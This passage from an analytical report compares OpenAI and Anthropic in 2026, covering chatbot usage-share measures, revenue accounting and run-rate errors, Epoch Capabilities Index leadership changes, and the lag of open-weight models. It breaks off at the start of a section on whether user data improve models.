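The totals also call for caution because Graphite's March and November editions are inconsistent. The March edition put the use of five assistants at 45 billion sessions a month. The November edition gave a total of 76 billion for September 2026, up 37 percent from a year earlier, which implies about 55 billion for September 2025. Graphite described worldwide use as nearly flat for the rest of 2025, so the two editions differ by about ten billion sessions a month. The November edition added DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's share, about 4 percent of the total, is too small to explain the gap. Either the estimates or the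 way Graphite combined them must have changed.

Sensor Tower's figures for May were 1.11 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, across 25 countries. Its share for ChatGPT is lower for a different reason. It seems to have calculated shares by adding up the users of every assistant, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts once for each. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 50 of them then start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100 percent to 67 percent, although it has lost no users.

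More than half of all assistant users may well still use ChatGPT, despite headlines about its share falling "below 50 percent", which Sensor Tower (2026) dated to March 2026. In Sensor Tower's data, ChatGPT's audience grew by 60 million between December 2025 and May 2026, while its share fell from 52.8 to 46.4 percent.

Apptopia's figures are the least favourable to OpenAI and the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Apptopia puts ChatGPT's daily app users at about twice Claude's, while Graphite puts its sessions at twelve times Claude's. For both to be right, the average ChatGPT user would have to open the assistant about six times as often in a day as the average Claude user. Nothing else in Apptopia's data suggests such a difference, and its estimates of time spent favour Claude. The mix of countries may explain some of the discrepancy, since only 8.8 percent of Graphite's sessions come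 from the United States, where Claude is unusually popular.

Apptopia's numbers also differ between reports. For January 2026, Nolan gave ChatGPT 45.3 percent of the app market, while Big Technology later gave it 41.8 percent of daily app users. Perhaps the set of apps or the definition had changed. Big Technology's comparison includes Meta's Muse, which the web rankings leave out.

The answer depends heavily on which rivals are counted. Momentic includes only general-purpose assistants that have their own website and at least about 50 million visits a month. That excludes Meta AI, which people use inside WhatsApp and Instagram.

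Momentic's list of seven assistants also leaves out Chinese assistants such as Doubao, Ernie and Qwen. DeepSeek gets 73.2 percent of the seven assistants' web visits in China, but that share is a poor guide to the Chinese market, where Doubao is larger. The omission also affects the worldwide rankings, which compare a mostly American list of products. Doubao had more average monthly users on iPhones than Gemini between January and May 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*.

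Even within that list, ChatGPT's share of web visits varies a lot by country. In September it was 68.2 percent in the United Kingdom and 46.8 percent in Vietnam, while in Italy Gemini was slightly ahead, with 44.8 percent to ChatGPT's 43.5.

### ChatGPT's share of web visits since January 2025

Web visits are the measure of chatbot use with the longest public record. ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from 86 percent in January 2025 to 64.5 percent a year later, according to Similarweb data reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*.

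The decline was uneven. In February 2025 ChatGPT was down to 76.5 percent in Momentic's series, mostly because DeepSeek had suddenly become famous and taken 12.1 percent. DeepSeek soon lost about half of that, and ChatGPT stayed at 78 to 79 percent from May until August. It then fell about 24.5 points in nine months, to a low of 53.7 percent in May 2026. Gemini, which Google was promoting through its other products, took most of that share, and Claude gained much of the rest in a surge in early 2026.

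ChatGPT's share has roughly levelled off since then. It recovered to 57.4 percent by September while Gemini's traffic declined, then slipped to 56.6 percent in October, when visits to Claude rose 24 percent from the month before.

Small movements like that last one may not reflect a real change. Momentic gives ChatGPT 73.1 percent for October 2025, but Infobae, citing the same provider's data as processed by the publisher Visual Capitalist, gives 71.8 percent. The two are also a point apart for September 2026. Their figures for visits to ChatGPT are close, but they differ on some of its rivals, especially Copilot, whose website was moving to a new address. These differences are far too small to explain the fall of more than 20 points between mid-2025 and May 2026.

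A product's share of visits can fall without its use falling. This table shows the visits behind the shares, with the May and September values calculated from the monthly changes that Momentic reports.

| Month | Visits to ChatGPT | Visits to all seven assistants | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6.17 billion | 8.43 billion | 73.1% |
| May 2026 | 5.57 billion | 10.37 billion | 53.7% |
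| September 2026 | 5.92 billion | 10.31 billion | 57.4% |
| October 2026 | 6.05 billion | 10.68 billion | 56.6% |

ChatGPT's visits fell by about a tenth between October 2025 and May 2026, but rivals' visits more than doubled, from 2.26 to 4.80 billion. If ChatGPT had kept all of its October visits, its share would still have dropped to 56 percent. Rivals' growth therefore explains about 17 of the 19 percentage points it lost.

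Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* makes the same point, that a leader with flat traffic looks like it is declining when the whole category is growing. That is true, but it's not entirely good news for OpenAI. Over the year to October 2026, visits to ChatGPT's site stayed flat while the seven websites together gained 2.25 billion monthly visits, so all of the growth went to its rivals.

Some of the missing growth went to ChatGPT's own app. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* suggested in 2025 that web traffic figures were missing a shift to faster-growing apps, and Graphite's later numbers support this. ChatGPT's combined web and app sessions were largely flat from July 2025 until June 2026, but rose by 24 percent over the year to September 2026. Sessions across all six assistants grew by 37 percent, so ChatGPT's share fell from about 89 to about 81 percent, a much smaller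 loss than on the web.

Commercial interests affect how firms present these figures, though not necessarily the figures themselves. Similarweb concludes in its article that brands can no longer follow only one assistant, and it sells a tool that follows several. Web share did fall by Similarweb's measure, but both that fall and the rise in sessions come from the company's own data.

### Which measure answers which question

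Counts of unique users are the best measure of how many people an assistant reaches, and surveys are a useful check because they don't rely on traffic data. *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent* reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 44 percent used ChatGPT and 24 percent used Gemini, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Sensor Tower's worldwide ratio for May was 1.7 to 1. The two cover different populations, but both suggest that ChatGPT reaches somewhat less than twice as many people as Gemini, a much smaller lead than its 81 percent share of sessions implies.

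Similarweb measures how often people return to an app by its "stickiness", the share of its monthly users who open it on a given day. ChatGPT's was the highest of four assistants in the first half of 2026, with Claude narrowly ahead of Gemini and Perplexity last. ChatGPT also led on the web, with 12 visits per visitor in September against about 8.4 for both Gemini and Claude. These figures are better evidence of a loyal audience than ChatGPT's total number of users, which includes people who try it once.

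The order is different when measured by time spent. Big Technology reported that Claude's daily app users spent an average of 27 minutes on it in September, compared with 23.1 minutes for ChatGPT's. The difference may reflect the kind of task more than attachment to the product, since working on a long document takes longer than asking for a recipe.

The user-data loop depends on how much OpenAI can learn from its users, and none of these measures captures that well. Sessions come closest, but they are a poor substitute for messages. Graphite's March study cited a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day for October 2025. Graphite's November figures imply around 1.6 billion sessions a day at about that time, or fewer than two prompts per session. Many people must open the app to reread an answer, or for no clear purpose, and those sessions add little or nothing to training. Sessions also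 vary widely in how much work they involve. Epoch AI points out that people can use models more intensely without starting more sessions, because newer models often write much longer responses.

User counts are least useful for judging revenue, and even in-app spending is a poor guide to it. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) reported Sensor Tower's ranking for the third quarter of 2026, in which ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the world's highest-earning app and Claude was eighth. The ranking covers in-app purchases but not API fees or business contracts, and Anthropic's total revenue for that quarter was higher than OpenAI's.

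## How OpenAI kept the most users and lost the lead in revenue

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, as Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported, while OpenAI's was around $3.5 billion. OpenAI fell behind even though its revenue nearly tripled over that year, because Anthropic's grew twelvefold.

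Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Most come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so newspapers mostly get its numbers from investors and unnamed insiders.

### Anthropic's rise from 2024 to late 2026

| Period | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue per Anthropic dollar |
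|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.39 billion | about $9.60 |
| 2025 | about $13 billion | $4.6 billion | nearly $3 |
| January to March 2026 | – | $4.7 billion | – |
| April to June 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.58 |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.59 |

The figure for OpenAI's 2024 revenue comes from Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took Anthropic's figures up to June from the prospectus. The 2025 ratio comes from PYMNTS, a payments news site, and OpenAI's total for that year is calculated from it. OpenAI's second-quarter figure is also calculated, from its reported growth of nearly 50 percent between the second and third quarters.

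Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the spring of 2026. People in the industry usually track revenue by *run rate*, which scales recent revenue up to a year, for example by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April 2026, passing OpenAI's $24 billion, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* (2026).

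Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026 exceeded its target for the whole year. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that target as about $15.2 billion.

Anthropic earned about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI in each of the last two quarters in the table, which suggests that the gap has stopped widening in proportion. The difference in dollars still grew, from roughly $5 billion to $7 billion.

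### One $100 sale in two sets of books

OpenAI and Anthropic count some sales differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger. Many businesses buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer pays the cloud company, which takes a cut and passes on the rest. These sales grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

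Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost. It argues it is the "principal" in the sale because it sets the price and delivers the service, as Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) explains. OpenAI counts only its own share of some comparable sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

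Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $16, and the model's developer spends $60 on computing and staff. The $16 is based on Reuters's estimate that cloud companies kept 16% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, but the $60 is invented for this example.

| | Counting the full sale | Counting only the developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| **Revenue in the developer's books** | **$100** | **$84** |
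| Cloud company's fee, recorded as a cost | $16 | $0 |
| Computing and staff | $60 | $60 |
| Operating profit | $24 | $24 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 24% | 29% |

The developer keeps the same $24 either way. Counting the full sale increases reported revenue by 19 percent but makes the business look less profitable for its size. Either method can be correct, depending on who controls the sale under each contract. But OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars.

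OpenAI is right that partner fees account for billions of Anthropic's revenue, but they don't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's fees to cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, to at least 17 percent of its revenue. If the share was similar in the third quarter, subtracting the fees would leave Anthropic with about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. OpenAI's figure may also need a deduction, because it must give Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

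Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI only if one excluded all its cloud sales, which would leave about $8.8 billion based on first-half proportions. That would be a strange comparison, because Anthropic receives most of the money from those sales.

### How $50 billion became $70 billion

On 29 September CNA carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion, which would have put it ahead of Anthropic again. Nine days later the run rate turned out to be about $50 billion. The higher figure was a mistake caused by the same difference in accounting.

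To compare OpenAI with Anthropic, investors "grossed up" OpenAI's figures to include its cloud partners' sales, as Anthropic does. This gave an estimate of $40 billion for August, according to a Financial Times account relayed in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. OpenAI then told investors that its revenue had grown by 70 percent. Business Today (2026) reports that investors applied this growth to the $40 billion, which gives $68 billion, or roughly $70 billion.

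The 70 percent growth rate did not apply to the $40 billion base. That base included partners' sales, while the $50 billion that OpenAI later gave did not. The starting dates also differed. CNA's source measured growth from the beginning of July, so the investors counted the growth that had already happened by August twice. If OpenAI reached $50 billion after growing 70 percent, it had started from about $29 billion.

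OpenAI's actual revenue for the quarter, $10 billion, supports the correction. A run rate that climbs steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion averages about $40 billion, which means $10 billion in three months. A 70 percent climb ending at $70 billion would have produced almost $14 billion.

News reports differ on who was at fault for the $70 billion figure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) described it as OpenAI's own earlier indication, while Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* blamed the investors' arithmetic.

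To interpret a run rate, readers need to know which sales it includes and which weeks it scales up. It is also partly a forecast. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. A busy month therefore raises the run rate as if usage will stay that high all year, although customers may use less the next month.

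Comparing Anthropic's run rate with its later revenue suggests that growth may have slowed after July. The company gave a run rate of $65 billion for the end of July, and its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $68 billion. If the July figure was that month's revenue times twelve, revenue grew only slightly in August and September. Third-quarter revenue was still 47 percent higher than second-quarter revenue, because a quarterly comparison uses averages and much of the growth had happened by July.

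### Why fewer users brought in more money

ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, but most of them pay nothing. Subscribers usually pay the same monthly fee whether they ask ten questions or a thousand. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay by the *token*, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and there is no natural limit to how many tokens a business can use.

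Programming uses many tokens. A request for a recipe takes a few hundred, while a coding agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may read dozens of files just to find a bug. It then writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and each step adds to the bill. A company can also run many agents at once, and they aren't counted as users.

In the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue came from business customers who paid based on usage, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 of these customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and more than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million. The five largest customers supplied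 about a quarter of the year's revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A quarter of first-half revenue would be roughly $4 billion.

OpenAI's advertising business is still smaller than that. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had earlier called them a last resort. In August the business was heading for $1 billion a year, and by the end of November it had reached an annual run rate of $3 billion. That is $2.50 a year for each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. The average will probably rise, since OpenAI plans to show advertisements more widely.

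Other calculations of revenue per user are less reliable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that businesses now bring in most of its revenue. If that was already true in the third quarter, consumers paid less than $5 billion, or at most about $4 per weekly user over three months. Dividing Anthropic's revenue by the number of Claude users would give a much higher figure, but it would be almost meaningless because most of the revenue comes from metered business use.

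Free users also cost money, because every answer takes computing time. AI Central argues that this burdens OpenAI more than Anthropic, whose customers mostly pay, and that is probably true. But both companies spend most of the money they burn on training new models, according to The Decoder, so free users are not the main reason OpenAI loses money.

The market argument for a growing lead depended on a large audience to fund the next product. ChatGPT's audience does bring in money, and advertising may bring in much more. But its popularity with the public gave OpenAI little advantage with the business customers who spend the most on AI. A bank choosing a tool for 5,000 programmers, for example, has little reason to care which chatbot is most popular.

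### OpenAI's recovery and its losses

In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than Anthropic's, which had risen by more than 140 percent in the quarter before. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's growth to new models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on agents for business customers. Sales rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-6 in September.

Growth then stopped, and the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's outlook for the fourth quarter. People familiar with the company told The Wall Street Journal that the main reason was a lukewarm reception for its next model, GPT-6.2. Two months is a short time, and OpenAI says it is still in the very early stages of turning the technology into revenue.

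The companies differ more in their losses than in their sales.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.09 | $0.03 |
| Adjusted operating margin | –109% | 15% |

A company has an operating loss when the cost of running its business exceeds its revenue. An *adjusted* margin leaves out some of those costs, which is how Anthropic could report a loss and a positive margin for the same quarter. OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from –150 percent in the second quarter, but its loss in dollars grew from $10.1 billion.

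Anthropic's profits are recent and not yet steady. It spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. It returned to a small loss in the third quarter, which Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, had expected because of payments to the company's foundation.

About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 involved no cash payment. It came from notes, a kind of loan that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company.

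Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion with all potential shares included, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). They later fell below $83 for a time, but by early December they were 45 percent above that price. OpenAI postponed its own listing until 2027 and was raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

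### Revenue from models less than six months old

Anthropic may find its revenue lead no easier to keep than OpenAI did. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's report on the prospectus. Anthropic also warned investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow".

Most of Anthropic's revenue therefore depends on products that did not exist half a year earlier. Loyal customers could produce the same 80 percent, because they have good reason to switch to a better model when Anthropic releases one. The figure therefore doesn't prove that customers would leave if Anthropic stopped improving its models. Its customers do seem to stay. As a group, those already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, even counting those who cut back or left.

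Separating loyalty from capability requires looking at periods when a company's newest model was not the best available, and 2026 had a few. The newsletter thezvi links Anthropic's slower third quarter to a run of models that users disliked, just as OpenAI's models became more impressive, though it also mentions claims that demand is weaker in summer. OpenAI's sales surged with GPT-6 and stalled with GPT-6.2.

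Customers' choices on OpenRouter, a service that lets software use many companies' models, fit this pattern. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on the two companies' models through OpenRouter. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after GPT-6 was released, then fell back to the mid-30s. OpenRouter exaggerates the effect because people use it to switch models easily.

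No company's total revenue collapsed in any of these episodes. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent in its weak quarter, and OpenAI's run rate stayed level after its disappointing release. Current capability seems to determine where new spending goes, while existing spending moves more slowly. A few months of data can't show how long the existing spending would last if a company continued to lag.

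Many of Anthropic's customers can use less or leave with little or no notice, so its contracts would not protect its revenue for long. The company expects its growth to slow and has begun to offer discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. Kahn puts its contracted but unearned revenue at $10.8 billion in June, less than it took in during that quarter.

Falling prices add to the pressure. OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20 percent in September. But customers pay extra for a model they consider better. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, free-to-download models processed more than half of all text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

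Anthropic may have a first-mover advantage of its own, in a narrower market than OpenAI's. Parekh attributes Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, its programming agent, and Claude Cowork, a similar tool for office work, and describes OpenAI, Google and others as having followed with competing products. As with OpenAI, though, it is hard to tell how much being early helped, because Anthropic's tools were also good, and so far its revenue has grown fastest when its models were among the best.

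## How quickly rivals matched OpenAI's models

Rivals needed about a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has usually had the best model since then, but by small margins, and Anthropic and Google have each overtaken it more than once. A lead of several years would have been worth more to OpenAI, because new business spending in 2026 seemed to go to whichever company had the best models.

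### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones solve almost all of it. Epoch AI therefore estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models that took several of them. In simplified form, the index assumes that

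expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. To use invented numbers, on a test with *D* = 150 and *k* = 0.2, a model at 140 would score 12 percent, a model at 150 would score 50 percent, and a model at 160 would score 88 percent. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the results at once, so a model doesn't have to take every test, but it needs at least four results.

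Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to give the scale convenient numbers. When the index was new, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly doubling the length of the tasks a model could complete, as measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under four weeks of progress.

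Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models or tests. It has also changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A model's score can therefore differ by a point or so between editions. Scores below come from the 1 September 2026 edition unless otherwise cited.

### Seventeen new leaders, nine changes of company

GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of these, for 98 days. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reported that "the lead has changed hands 17 times" and interpreted the short leads as a sign of much fiercer competition.

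But Epoch AI was counting models, and OpenAI often beat its own records. Epoch later published the dates and scores of the record-setting models, in separate lists for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Merging the two lists gives 18 records up to June 2026, including GPT-4's. This table groups them by company.

| Company in the lead | From | Days in the lead | Record-setting models |
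|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
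| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5 |

The leading company changed nine times. The other eight times the record was broken, OpenAI beat its own model. OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records, Anthropic three and Google two. OpenAI led on about 80 percent of the days between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026, or 73 percent if GPT-4's long stay at the top is excluded. No rival kept the lead for as long as three months.

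Five of OpenAI's records belong to "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. Without them, the lead would still have changed companies nine times, on the same dates, because OpenAI's standard models would have taken it instead.

The small size of the leads is a better reason for caution. The median record beat the previous one by only two points, or about seven weeks of progress, and some of the differences are too small to trust. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but the 90 percent uncertainty range around each score is about six points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead in Epoch's June edition, and nobody can tell from these scores which company had the better model that summer.

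OpenAI's lead over the best rival model was sometimes larger. It was 3.1 points when GPT-5 came out and 5.8 points when GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026. A gap of 5.8 points is about five months of progress at the average rate, but Anthropic closed it in 47 days. Each company's released models improve in jumps, so a rival that looks five months behind may have a much better model nearly ready.

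### Three gaps that closed

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 2, released that July, scored almost seven points lower. Claude 3 Opus effectively tied GPT-4 on 29 February 2024 with a score of 126.5, and OpenAI moved ahead again 40 days later with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that scored 127.6.

GPT-4 stayed at the top for a year partly because rivals were slow to catch up and partly because OpenAI was slow to improve on it. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, scored 126.0, no better than the original GPT-4. If OpenAI had released a stronger model that autumn, GPT-4 would have lost the top place sooner, but OpenAI would have led Anthropic for longer.

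OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The full o1 followed on 17 December with a score of 142.7, which was 7.5 points above the best model from any other company. Three other companies came close to o1's score or passed it within four months.

| Model | Company | Released | Days after o1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 34 | 139.7 |
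| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 69 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 104 | 144.6 |

Epoch's figure of 98 days for o1 dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier.

DeepSeek-R1 scored three points below o1 on this index, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores do not quite overlap. It beat o1-preview and o1-mini, which had been released four months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model whose score was too close to o1's to tell the two apart.

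Rivals closed this gap quickly even though o1 depended on a new method. Distillation and researchers changing employers may both have helped. Rivals also knew from September that the method worked, so they did not have to risk spending a year on an idea that might fail.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra took the overall lead with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. It set a record of 170 on mathematics tests but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering, the field that earns Anthropic much of its revenue.

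Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then led a different index, compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. On Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is eight points above Astra's September score and about six above the level projected for mid-November from the earlier trend.

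Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, counts 12 changes of leading company up to that point. The nine changes in the table, plus those from Astra and Fable 5.2, make 11. A short lead for Gemini 4 Carbon between those two would make 12, though small revisions to older scores could also explain the difference.

OpenAI answered in late November with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, reports that Fable 5.2 stayed ahead on the Artificial Analysis index at its most expensive setting, but that the leading models were tied at 62 one setting lower. Most of the user feedback thezvi collected was negative, because Astra could solve extremely hard problems and still misunderstand what people wanted it to do. Benchmarks state the task precisely, so they may miss this kind of failure, and two models with the same score can differ a great deal in daily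 work.

### Free-to-download models and unreleased ones

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. The time these models take to match the best closed ones shows how long a leader can offer something people can't get for free.

Epoch AI estimated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than the highest-scoring open-weight model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up if the model scored higher than the best model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

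Open models lagged by an average of four months, or six months on a stricter test that required the open model's main score to be higher. The average gap of eight points fits the stricter figure better, since it equals almost seven months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models had fallen slightly further behind.

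Open-weight models may have caught up a little since May. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release in July. By the stricter test, the best closed model had passed that level a little over four months earlier, on 5 March. Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

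A lag of four to six months is short, which is consistent with Luke Sernau's "no moat" memo, but it is evidently long enough for the leaders to charge for their newest models.

The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Leading companies also withhold some of their best models from the public. For example, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI offers its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers.

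Unreleased models could also hide a lead over other large companies. METR examined Anthropic's internal models in autumn 2026. According to Globaia, METR found that the company's scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. If rivals had no similar speed-up, Anthropic's lead would be growing faster than public scores suggest. METR studied only Anthropic, so its finding doesn't show whether the others were falling behind.

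### Whether users followed the best model

If people moved to whichever model was best, ChatGPT's share of users would fall after a rival took the lead and recover after OpenAI regained it. The table shows the leading company on Epoch's index alongside ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites, using the Similarweb-based figures given earlier.

| Month | Company with the best model | ChatGPT's share of web visits |
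|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | 86% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | 76.5% |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | about 78% |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | 73.1% |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | 64.5% |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | 53.7% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic for two days, then OpenAI | 57.4% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, or possibly Google | 56.6% |

ChatGPT's share hardly tracked OpenAI's lead in model scores. It fell about 24 points between August 2025 and May 2026, even though OpenAI had the top-scoring model on all but 23 days of that period. Those 23 days followed Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November, which prompted an emergency response at OpenAI, but ChatGPT's share had already fallen about five points before that release. Anthropic then had the top-scoring model for most of the summer of 2026, and ChatGPT's share rose.

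People may take months to hear about a better assistant and try it, so shares could respond to a rival's lead with a delay. There is too little evidence to measure that delay. Rivals led for only 125 days between January 2025 and early September 2026, spread over three periods, and a delay of unknown length could fit almost any pattern in the shares.

Users can move quickly to a new model. DeepSeek's usage surged briefly within weeks of R1's release, although R1 never had the highest score. R1 was free and suddenly famous, and it was probably many people's first chance to use a reasoning model without paying.

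Part of the explanation may be that most people never use the model that sets the record. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday conversation, scored 143.6 in May 2026, about 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Google's fast model that month, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 154.4. OpenAI could therefore have the best model while many ChatGPT users were getting answers from a weaker one than Gemini users were. The scores may exaggerate the difference users would notice, because the index rewards long reasoning that simple everyday questions don't need.

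Business revenue didn't follow the overall score either. Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's in early April 2026, when OpenAI's best model was 3.6 points ahead of Anthropic's. Companies were buying models for a particular job, usually programming, and the best general model is not always the best at programming, as Astra's results in September showed.

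## Whether user data made the leader's models better

By October 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, yet OpenAI's best model has usually been only weeks ahead of its rivals'. If the user-data loop were as strong as Kai-Fu Lee and others expected, those prompts should have given OpenAI a larger lead. User data seem to improve products, mostly in ways that the people who supply the data notice. But there is little sign that the data have made OpenAI's models more capable overall than those of companies with far fewer users.

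### From a conversation to a better model

A company can collect several kinds of data from one conversation, and all of them can mislead it.

| What the company sees | How it can use this | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | To learn what people want and test new models on similar requests | The most common requests may be ones that models already handle well |
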